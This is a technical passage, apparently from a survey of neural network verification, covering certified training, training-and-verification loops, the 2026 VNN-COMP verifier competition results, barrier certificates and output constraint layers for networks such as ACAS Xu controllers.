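Melis and colleagues have since proposed AD-CERT, which first trains a teacher network adversarially, on the worst inputs that a search finds. A second network, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions even at such inputs, while an IBP term keeps the student's bounds narrow. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.2 percent clean and 65.1 percent certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.7 percent clean and 35.8 percent certified accuracy at 8/255.

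They call these results state of the art for ReLU networks, but they compared them with an earlier benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of Kaulen and colleagues' retuned networks is about half a percentage point lower than AD-CERT's. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.7 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for AD-CERT. SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, had already reached 40.4 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

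At 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed to change the teacher's correct answer for 72.4 percent of the images. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and the verifier's failure does not show that the teacher is unsafe. For the teacher's student, the attacks failed on 68.4 percent of the images and the verifier proved robustness for 65.1 percent, leaving about 3 percent undecided. The student is probably a little less robust than the teacher, but the verifier can prove far more of its robustness.

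The same effect appears on handwritten digits. Flinkow and colleagues obtained proofs for 46 percent of the test images at radius 0.2 with networks trained using QLL and adversarial search. Kaulen and colleagues report proofs for 94 percent at the larger radius of 0.3, and higher clean accuracy, with networks trained using plain IBP. The comparison is rough because their networks were larger and their verifier had ten times as long per image, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training on bounds is the better way to obtain such proofs.

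Like the Marabou proofs, these proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of test images. Certified accuracy is a statistical estimate for other photographs of the same kind, and it is slightly optimistic because of the tuning. A developer can run the verifier on each new image, but these images have no labels, so a proof would show that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

### Do accurate networks with easy proofs exist?

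The lack of progress at large radii raises the question of whether IBP has reached a limit in principle. Baader and colleagues proved that, in one sense, it has not. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region and any error $\delta>0$. There is a ReLU network for which, on every box $B$ in the region, the IBP result $n^\#(B)$ satisfies

$$[\,l+\delta,\;u-\delta\,]\;\subseteq\; n^\#(B)\;\subseteq\;[\,l-\delta,\;u+\delta\,]$$

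where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$. The network is thus close to $f$ at every point, and IBP overestimates its range by very little on any box. The proof cuts $f$ into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. It then cuts off each slice at its full height, much like the extra layer in the example above, so that IBP cannot overestimate any slice by more than that height.

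Such networks can be enormous. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to most common activation functions and introduced a smaller building block, which takes 22 ReLU neurons for a function of five inputs. But the construction may need one block for every grid cell, and a five-input grid with 100 steps per input has ten billion cells.

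Wang and colleagues also showed that no efficient general construction is likely to exist. They studied the problem of finding the range of a network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, to within an error $\delta$. If $\delta$ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial, because one can always answer "1/2". For any smaller $\delta$ it is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network whose highest output is above $1/2+\delta$ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most $1/2-\delta$ otherwise. If such networks could be efficiently converted into ones that suit IBP, a single pass would give the range and so solve the logical problem.

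Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, then found a limit that more computing cannot remove. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be positive at the middle point and negative at the other two. Neighbourhoods with a radius below 1 do not touch, so requiring the correct sign throughout each one creates no contradiction. Yet IBP cannot prove any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, correct at every radius below 1.

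Because the network is continuous, if it is right at every radius below 1, its output must be exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the neighbourhoods meet. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two such points, the IBP bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that value. IBP therefore cannot rule out an output of 0 on this smaller interval, although the true output is positive there. The improved absolute-value network shows the same effect. Its output is 1 at both −1 and 1, and IBP still gives bounds of 0 to 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, where the true output is at most 0.5.

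For networks with one hidden layer the limit is stricter. Suppose the points are 2 apart, their labels alternate, and IBP must prove that the network gives each point's label everywhere within 0.5 of that point. The neighbourhoods are then 1 apart, but with nine or more points IBP cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer, however wide, even though some of these networks are robust on all the points.

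The existence theorem and the three-point limit are compatible because the theorem allows a small error. For the three points and a radius of 0.9, there is a continuous function that is 1 throughout the middle neighbourhood and −1 throughout the other two. With $\delta=0.5$, the theorem guarantees a network whose IBP bounds for this function stay above 0.5 in the middle and below −0.5 at the sides, so IBP proves all three labels. Another network does the same for a radius of 0.99, but no single network works for all radii below 1. The hardness result concerns the time it takes to find such networks, which the existence theorem does not cover.

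Mirman and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that their limit explains why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy, because the benchmarks fix one radius in advance. If images of different classes are more than twice that radius apart, a suitable network exists. Baader and colleagues point out that failing to find one then means that the network was too small or that training failed.

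### Proofs for a whole region

The limits above apply to a single IBP pass over a whole box. Splitting the box avoids them, because the IBP error shrinks with the size of the pieces. If a network satisfies a property with some margin throughout a box, a fine enough split always yields a proof. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) builds splitting into training and applies it to global properties such as those of ACAS Xu.

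ART measures how far an output is from satisfying the postcondition. For the condition "$y_1$ is at least $y_2$", this distance is $\max\big((y_2-y_1)/\sqrt2,\;0\big)$. When two conditions are joined by "and", the distance is the larger of their two distances, and when they are joined by "or", it is the smaller. ART computes bounds on the network's outputs for a region of inputs, and its correctness loss is the largest distance for any output within those bounds. In each round, it changes the weights to lower this loss together with the ordinary prediction loss. It also halves the regions with the largest correctness loss, each along the input variable that seems to contribute most to that loss.

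Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether a car should report an object or ignore it. The rule is never to ignore an object that is in front of the car and stationary or approaching. With the initial weights, IBP allows the score for "ignore" to exceed the score for "report" by up to 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375, at the highest speed and the smallest angle, so the network does violate the rule, but IBP's bound is nearly twice the true value. Splitting the range of each input in half lowers the largest bound to 9.125. After 11 rounds of training, with the input region split into 76 pieces, the correctness loss was zero for every piece.

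A correctness loss of zero is a proof because the bounds contain every output the network can produce for inputs in a piece, and the loss is zero only if all the outputs within the bounds satisfy the postcondition. The pieces together cover the whole precondition, so the property holds for every input it applies to. In DL2, by contrast, a loss of zero covers only a single input. However, ART's distance is also zero for an exact tie, so a rule that demands a strictly higher score needs a small extra margin.

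For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues replaced IBP with tighter linear bounds and split the inputs into up to 5,000 regions before training. They started from the 45 existing networks, of which 36 violated at least one of their properties. ART produced a provably correct version of every network, though the new versions disagreed with the originals on some inputs. Training took just over a minute per network on average. Without splitting, ART succeeded for 94 percent of the unsafe networks and 89 percent of the safe ones.

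Splitting works here because these networks have only five inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 pieces, while doing the same for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image would give $2^{3072}$. ART is therefore a method for controllers with few inputs, and certified training for images has to use one small box around each example.

Training is not guaranteed to reach a loss of zero. Lin and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether two vehicles will collide, with 500 properties that each cover the region around one data point. The network from an earlier study satisfied 328 of them. 100 rounds of ART produced proofs for 481, but gradient descent had settled in a local minimum and the total loss was still positive. The 481 proofs are still valid because each depends only on the loss for its own region. The other 19 properties could be false, or true with bounds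 too loose to prove them, and the loss alone does not distinguish these cases.

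## What does repeating training and verification achieve?

If a developer repeats training and verification, and accepts a network only when a sound verifier proves that it satisfies the property, then any accepted network will satisfy the property. But if training goes poorly, the loop may never produce a network that passes. How often it succeeds depends on the training algorithm, the verifier and the property.

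### The loop and its gate

The loop runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the data.
2. Run a verifier on the property.
3. If the verifier proves the property, accept the network and stop.
4. If it finds a counterexample, add that input to the training set.
5. Train again and return to step 2.

In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues trace this use of the loop to NeVer, a tool from 2011. Step 4 needs a target for the new example. Sometimes the developer knows the correct output and can use that. If not, the loss can penalise the violation directly, as DL2 does.

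A sound verifier never proves a false property, so the safety argument rests on step 3 alone and holds however badly the training went.

A sound verifier never passes an unsafe network, no matter how many times training and verification are repeated. If the verifier were replaced by a random test that an unsafe network passes one time in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe candidates passes would be $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. Repetition also adds risk if the verifier has a bug, because each attempt is another chance for an unsafe network to pass. The developer therefore has to trust the verifier instead of the learning algorithm.

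### How a complete verifier decides

Once we fix whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce this combination form a region with flat sides. Computers can search that region for a counterexample efficiently using linear programming. Checking every combination would show whether the property holds, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2\times10^{90}$.

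Branch and bound usually avoids most of them. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole region, and if these prove the property, it is finished. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into the case where that ReLU is on and the case where it is off, and computes tighter bounds for each. It drops every case it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. Take the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2), \qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

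and the property "$y$ is at most 0.5". The first two ReLUs lie between 0 and 1 and the last between 1 and 3, so interval bounds give only $y\le 1+1-1=1$. Now split on the first ReLU. If $x\ge 0$, the middle term is zero and the last is at least 2, so $y\le 1-2=-1$. If $x\le 0$, the first term is zero, so $y\le 1-1=0$. Both cases are proved, and the verifier has looked at two cases instead of eight.

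Current tools add many refinements. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best ones compute linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. PyRAT can split the input range when the network is small and the ReLUs when it is large. NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logical puzzles: it records why a combination of choices failed so that it doesn't explore that combination again. Many tools also begin with a quick search for a counterexample, because finding one proves that the network violates the property.

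No known method is fast in every case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem belongs to the class NP because anyone who knows the right on-off pattern can confirm the counterexample with one linear program. It is also as hard as any problem in that class, because a network can encode the logical puzzle 3-SAT. This puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. For this clause, the network computes

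$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. An output $y_1$ equals 1 minus the sum of these terms. A second output $y_2$ adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ over all variables, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input with $y_1\ge1$ and $y_2\le0$ therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses 100 networks of this kind, half with a solution and half without, because the correct answers are known in advance. Four tools got all 100 right in 2026. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

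In practice every verifier has a time limit, so it can also return "unknown". This result is not evidence for or against the property, and it leaves the loop with no proof to accept and no counterexample to train on. The developer can allow more time, try another tool, split the region by hand, or use certified training to make the bounds tighter.

Too many undecided cases can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks from certified training, checked at radius 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network was proved robust on 66.0 percent of the test images, with timeouts on 6.6 percent. The wider one was proved robust on 60.3 percent, with timeouts on 14.3 percent. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the totals would be 72.6 percent for the narrower network and 74.6 percent for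 the wider one, so either network could be the more robust.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the July 2026 competition. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 cases. Each case is one network with one property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 cases, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

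| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
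| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The 94 percent figure is not an estimate for an arbitrary network. Almost a third of the cases come from the tiny sentence classifiers, which raises the figure, but the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude the cases that simple bounds could prove, which lowers it.

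Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including those on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool proved all 18 cases for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 of 200 cases undecided for transformers about two thousand times smaller, whose attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. It also decided only 38 of 60 cases from networks built by certified training, in a benchmark that deliberately includes cases that had timed out before.

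SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs one adversarial search and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It decided 46 percent of all cases. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 92 percent. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, when it decided 2,575 cases on 16 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The two totals do not measure progress, because the set of benchmarks changed.

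### Wrong answers

In 2026 the organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers in the main track, 955 of them from a single new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The total combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. In the loop, an invalid counterexample causes a round of unnecessary training, whereas a false proof lets an unsafe network pass verification.

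In 2025, the number of wrong answers depended heavily on the rules. It was 62 when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance meant that they accepted more counterexamples, each of which could make another tool's proof count as a wrong answer. In 2026, only an exact counterexample could overturn a proof.

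The competition counts a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The competition's rules provide no way to tell whether its 77 additional proofs are correct.

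One response is to test verifiers on problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. On a 60-case benchmark built this way, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A developer would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

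### SpecRepair on aircraft and images

SpecRepair runs the loop on an existing network that violates its property. It saves time by using the verifier as little as possible. A global search looks for inputs where the satisfaction function $s$ is negative, and the verifier runs only when the search finds none. For each counterexample $x_i$, the training loss gains a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}+\sum_i \mu_i\,\max\big(0,\,-s(f_w(x_i))\big)$$

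Each weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1 and doubles whenever retraining has failed to remove its counterexample.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested this on 36 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of three hours each. SpecRepair produced a verified network in 28 cases, ran out of time in six, and returned "unknown" in two. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on a median of 99.5 percent of random inputs. Another tool, nRepair, succeeded in 29 cases and was much faster, but its networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6 percent of inputs. DL2, which trains without a verifier, produced a network that passed verification in three cases.

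All the successes in these totals concern property 2, which accounts for 33 of the 36 cases. According to the original ACAS Xu study, experts had judged violations of this property acceptable. None of the tools repaired the other three cases, which were property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties on one network. ART had already succeeded on all 45 networks for the properties in its own tests, so the loop is not clearly the best method for this system.

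SpecRepair made a digit classifier robust around a single test image, at a radius of 0.03, in all 100 cases. The repaired networks had a median accuracy of 96.0 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for the original network. Repairing the classifier for ten images together also always succeeded, but accuracy fell to 93.1 percent. With 25 images together, three of four attempts succeeded. Judging by these results, the loop is not practical for making a classifier robust around thousands of images.

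### Ouroboros and networks inside computer systems

Ouroboros trains networks for databases, storage and memory management. The networks have at most about a dozen inputs and one or two hidden layers. Ouroboros extends the basic loop by collecting several counterexamples after each failed verification and sampling more points around them. It also tests each new network on the old counterexamples first, to avoid running verification on networks with obvious faults.

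| Task | Rule | Ordinary training | Basic loop | Ouroboros | Accuracy, ordinary / verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record in a database | at most 1,000 places off | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s | not compared |
| Predict how long a memory object lasts | at most one class off | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0 / 87.6% |
| Estimate the size of a query result | narrower query, no higher estimate | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9 / 88.0% |
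| Predict storage delay | longer queue, no shorter delay | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1 / 97.7% |
| Test membership in a set | at most 2.5% false positives | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9 / 99.5% |

The verified networks lost little or no accuracy. The last rule is weaker than the others because it allows some wrong answers, and the verifier proves only that their share is small enough. Even so, repeating training and verification cut false positives from 56.2 percent in the ordinary network to 2.2 percent in the verified one.

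Wei and colleagues also tried training on computed bounds, in the style of CROWN-IBP, for a four-layer database index. The loop of training and verification produced a verified network in four hours, while the bound-based training had not finished after 24 hours. This suggests that training on counterexamples works well when there are few inputs to search, but the result comes from a single network with a single input, so it does not contradict the success of certified training on images.

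A verified network can still be a poor choice. The database index took 351 microseconds for a single lookup, about 1,800 times as long as a conventional B-tree, but used a seventh of the memory. The verified membership test was slower than a conventional Bloom filter and needed about five times the memory. Moving data to and from the graphics processor explains part of the delay.

### How many safe models the loop misses

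When repeated training and verification fails to produce a safe network, it is usually impossible to know whether one exists. Boetius and colleagues could tell for 100 linear models from a database index, each with one input. A straight line deviates most from its permitted range at one end of an interval, so each property reduces to two inequalities. An exact solver then finds the best model that satisfies these inequalities, if one exists.

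With a permitted error of 100, the exact solver found a valid model in 72 of the 100 cases, SpecRepair in 58, and an earlier version of Ouroboros, from 2021, in 30. The two loops therefore missed a valid model in 14 and 42 cases where one existed. With a permitted error of 150, the three methods succeeded in 97, 94 and 77 cases. Even for straight lines, imperfect learning caused the loops to miss many valid models, though it did not cause them to return unsafe ones.

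### When the loop is certain to stop

Boetius and colleagues also asked whether the loop must end after finitely many rounds. They assume that each retraining finds the best weights that satisfy the property at all counterexamples collected so far. If the loop stops, its result is also the best for the full property, because the loop has imposed only some of the constraints and adding the others could not give a better result.

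For linear models, the loop of training and verification always stops if the verifier returns the worst counterexample each time. On a box of inputs, the worst point of a linear function is a corner. Once the model satisfies the property at a corner, the verifier cannot return that corner again. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so at most 32 rounds can fail. The same argument applies to a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron.

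Repeated training and verification may never finish if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples, as most do. Take the model $f(x)=\theta-x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, with the rule that the output is never negative, which requires $\theta$ to be at least 1. Suppose training picks the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies the rule on the counterexamples found so far. The verifier could return the increasing sequence 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always below 1/2. Training would raise $\theta$ to each value in turn, and the loop would never end. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample would return $x=1$ first, and retraining once would give $\theta=1$.

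The loop can also run forever on a neural network if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs, because the counterexamples can move towards infinity. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop stops when the inputs are bounded, as they are for ACAS Xu and for images.

Under stronger assumptions, requiring a safety margin would guarantee that repeated training and verification end after finitely many rounds. Suppose retraining always achieves $s\ge\delta$ at every stored counterexample, and changing the inputs by a distance $r$ never changes $s$ by more than $Lr$. Since $s$ is negative at a new counterexample, that point must lie more than $\delta/L$ away from every stored one. A bounded region can contain only finitely many points this far apart. But with five inputs between 0 and 1 and $\delta/L=0.01$, this argument only limits the number of rounds to ten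 billion, and gradient descent may fail to achieve the margin in any round.

The theoretical difficulty with ordinary verifiers did not occur in the experiments. The loop usually needed fewer rounds with the worst counterexamples, but on ACAS Xu and handwritten digits it usually finished sooner with the first one found, because finding the worst takes longer. Developers limit the time or number of rounds anyway, so a loop that would never end counts as another failure to produce a verified network.

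### Training the proof itself

The loop can also train a network that serves as evidence about another system. This helps with the gap that Bak and Tran exposed in ACAS Xu, where properties of single advisories did not prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Suppose a controller and its surroundings together take the state $x$ to the next state $F(x)$. A barrier function $V$ shows that the system stays safe for ever if it meets three conditions:

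- $V(x)\le 0$ for every starting state.
- $V(x)>0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $V(x)\le 0$, then $V(F(x))\le 0$.

The system starts in a state where $V(x)\le 0$, every step from such a state leads to another, and no unsafe state has $V(x)\le 0$. The states with $V(x)\le 0$ therefore form an invariant, a set that the system never leaves. Although each condition concerns at most one step, together they guarantee that the system stays safe for any number of steps.

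For example, let the next state be $0.9x$ plus a disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5. The system starts between −1 and 1, and states beyond ±10 are unsafe. The function $V(x)=|x|-5$ certifies safety because whenever $|x|\le5$, the next state's absolute value is at most $4.5+0.5=5$. A learner might instead propose $|x|-3$. This fails at $x=3$, where the next state can be 3.2, and a verifier would return that point as a counterexample for retraining. The system is still safe, so a rejected certificate does not show that the system is dangerous.

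Finding a suitable $V$ by hand is difficult for complicated systems, but a neural network can learn one from simulated states. The proof depends only on the three conditions, not on how $V$ was found. Learning errors can again leave the developer without a certificate, but they cannot make an unsafe system pass as long as the verifier is sound and $F$ describes the real system.

The 2026 competition included two benchmarks of this type. In one, cersyve, the designers merged the controller, the system's motion and the certificate into a single network so that an ordinary verifier could check it over the entire state space. The tasks have two to six state variables, and each comes with one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. Three tools decided all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

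The other benchmark concerns a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function, which works like an energy that falls at every step until the drone comes to rest. Two tools decided all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples in 12, while no other tool proved any. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, because many verifiers cannot handle sines and cosines. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the network, and extending them to the drone would require a bound on the difference between the network and the drone's actual motion.

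## Can the architecture rule out violations?

A developer can rule out violations of some safety properties by adding a constraint layer, a final step that replaces any forbidden output with a permitted one. The network then satisfies the property whatever its weights are, although poor training can still make its outputs less useful. The layer must compute a permitted output for every new input, often within milliseconds, which limits the rules it can enforce.

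### Moving an output to the permitted side

Suppose a network sets the power of two motors that share one supply, and the rule is that $y_1+y_2$ must be at most 1. If the network computes (0.9, 0.5), the sum is 1.4, which breaks the rule. The nearest permitted output is (0.7, 0.3). For any single linear rule $a^\top y\le b$, one formula gives this point:

$$y=\hat y-\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top\hat y-b\big)$$

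Here $\hat y$ is the raw output. In the example, $a=(1,1)$ and $b=1$, so the ReLU returns the excess of 0.4. Since $\lVert a\rVert^2=2$, each output drops by 0.2. If the raw output already satisfies the rule, the ReLU returns zero and the layer changes nothing. Both $a$ and $b$ may depend on the input, so a rule can be stricter in some situations than in others.

Gradient descent can train the network with the layer in place, because the layer's formula has a gradient almost everywhere. But part of the gradient disappears when the raw output breaks the rule. For example, the layer turns both (0.9, 0.5) and (1.9, 1.5) into (0.7, 0.3), so the loss is the same for both and training doesn't favor the smaller violation. If the desired output were (0.4, 0.4), gradient descent on this one example would move the raw output from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7) and stop. The layer would turn that into (0.5,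 0.5), which is permitted but isn't the desired output. Other examples change the same weights and may move the network away from such a point. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how close this kind of training comes to the best solution, particularly when the layer changes the output a lot.

### Several linear rules at once

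When a network must satisfy several rules, correcting one violation can cause another. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives a single formula that corrects all the violations together. The formula moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the rules that the output already satisfies, so those rules stay satisfied. It requires that every input has at least one output satisfying all the rules, and that the rules are linearly independent. A network with two output values can therefore have at most two rules, though each rule may set both a lower and an upper limit.

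*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit on the number of rules by trying combinations of rules. Suppose the motors must also satisfy $y_1\le 0.6$ and $y_2\ge 0$. For each rule and each pair of rules, the layer computes the point nearest to (0.9, 0.5) at which those rules hold with equality. This gives six candidates. The first rule alone gives (0.7, 0.3), which breaks the limit on $y_1$. Only (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0) satisfy all three rules, and the layer returns (0.6, 0.4) because it is nearer. If any permitted output exists, at least one candidate satisfies all the rules. The full method can also learn to shift a candidate along a boundary.

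The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 21,699 for a network with five outputs and 20 rules. Zhao and colleagues tested their layer, CAffNet, on optimisation problems with five outputs and eight rules, more rules than HardNet's assumptions allow. CAffNet broke no rules, while HardNet broke nearly every rule that required an exact equality, usually by a small amount. For 1,000 problems, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds, HardNet took 0.002 seconds and a conventional solver took about 26 seconds, so CAffNet may still be fast enough where a solver is too slow.

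### Curved rules and small remaining violations

Some rules, such as a limit on the length of a force vector, have curved boundaries. This limit is convex, meaning that if it permits two outputs, it also permits every point on the straight line between them. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex rules by describing the permitted outputs as the overlap of two simpler sets. Its layer projects onto each set in turn, repeatedly, and the results converge to the permitted output nearest the network's original one.

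In practice, a layer has to stop after a fixed number of rounds, at which point Πnet's output satisfies every equality but may still slightly violate an inequality. Grontas and colleagues call their solutions "feasible-by-design", which for inequalities means that running enough rounds makes the violation as small as the developer wants. In tests with up to 1,000 outputs, they accepted violations of up to 0.001, and their layer stayed well below that. If a developer can prove that the remaining violation is at most 0.001, enforcing $y_1+y_2\le 0.999$ guarantees the original rule.

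For rules that are not convex, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace each rule with a linear approximation at the current output, take a step towards satisfying it, and repeat:

$$y\leftarrow y-J^\top\big(JJ^\top+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}r(y)$$

The vector $r(y)$ contains the current violations, $J$ contains the slopes of the rules, and the damping term $\varepsilon$ keeps the steps short. For the rule $y^2\le 1$ and a raw output of 2, the steps without damping give 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, so the violation shrinks rapidly but never reaches zero.

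Goertzen and colleagues prove that the sum of squared violations shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step if a permitted output exists, the rules do not change too abruptly, the damping is strong enough, and the slope of the total violation stays large enough wherever the output is still forbidden. This last condition can fail in ordinary cases. For a rule that keeps a robot outside an ellipse, the slope is zero at the centre, so a raw output exactly there would stay there unless another rule moved it.

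The test used such an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. After 500 steps per output, the average violations were close to zero. In the worst of 100 test cases, the obstacle rule, which requires a value of at least 1, fell short by 0.006, and one of the equations of motion was off by 0.058. With a penalty alone, the corresponding worst-case violations were 0.045 and 0.209. The layer makes violations much smaller but does not rule them out in practice.

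*DiffSlack* (2026) describes another approach, in which a second network predicts a point inside the permitted set. A search along the line from that point to the raw output then finds a permitted point. This works for oddly shaped sets, but the second network has to learn to supply the permitted starting point that the search needs.

### Correcting the advisories of ACAS Xu

Property 3 joins its conditions on the four turns with "or", so the permitted outputs do not form a convex set. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple way to enforce such rules when only the order of the scores matters. This is true of nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties, but not property 1, which limits the size of a score.

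Their layer first checks which preconditions hold at the current input. If the scores break any of the corresponding rules, it looks for an order that satisfies all of them and rearranges the existing scores to match. For example, if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, 0.1, and "weak left" has 0.3, the layer can satisfy property 3 by swapping the two scores. It keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules permit it, so it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one only if the correct answer breaks a rule.

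Leino and colleagues compared their self-correcting layer with ART, which had already produced safe versions of all 45 networks by retraining them on computed bounds. The layer also made all 45 safe.

| Networks | Method | Safe | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe networks | ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| 36 unsafe networks | Self-correction | 36 | 100% |
| 9 safe networks | ART | 9 | 94.3% |
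| 9 safe networks | Self-correction | 9 | 100% |

The study calls the last column accuracy, and by that measure ART lost nearly six percentage points. But the training data are not public, so the study used the original networks' outputs as the correct answers. The column therefore measures agreement with the original networks and does not show whether ART's networks were further than the originals from the lookup table. The test also contained no input at which the layer had to change the advisory, so the 100 percent does not measure how good its corrections are.

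Most of the unsafe networks violate property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from being the least preferred advisory. The layer can always repair this by rearranging the less preferred scores, which leaves the first choice unchanged. If the aircraft uses only that choice, the repair does not affect its flight. Leino and colleagues point out that the order can matter when the system is unsure of the intruder's position and averages scores over several possible positions.

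The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, which made each ACAS Xu prediction up to eight times slower. The extra time depends on the rules and the number of outputs, not on the size of the network. The layer added 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with 24 million parameters. That classifier had to keep its five highest-scoring classes within one family, such as types of fish. It broke this rule on about 98 percent of inputs without the layer and on none with it.

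### Rules that offer alternatives

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) extends exact enforcement from the order of scores to their values. It enforces linear rules joined by "and" and "or", including rules that apply only to certain inputs. Rules with "or" are difficult because a solver for linear problems may mix the alternatives. If the rule is "$y\le-1$ or $y\ge1$", mixing the two allows $y=0$, which the rule forbids.

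The remedy is to calculate the size of the correction for each alternative before mixing them. For a raw output of 0.2, moving to 1 is a correction of 0.8 and moving to −1 is a correction of 1.2. Any mixture of the two has a weighted average above 0.8, so the solver minimizes the correction by choosing only the first alternative. At a raw output of 0, the corrections are equal, and the solver must return a corner of its solution set, which again belongs to a single alternative.

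The solver has to go through every combination of alternatives from the rules that apply. Ten rules with four alternatives each give about a million combinations. Pal and Li also describe a version that needs less computation because it treats each rule separately, but it can return forbidden outputs.

| Method | Rules it handles | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | independent linear rules | exact | no more rules than outputs |
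| CAffNet | any number of linear rules | exact | many combinations to try |
| Πnet | convex rules | exact for equalities, approximate for inequalities | repeated projections |
| HardNet++ | general nonlinear rules | approximate, under conditions | hundreds of steps per output |
| Self-correcting network | order of the scores | exact, or no answer | says nothing about their size |
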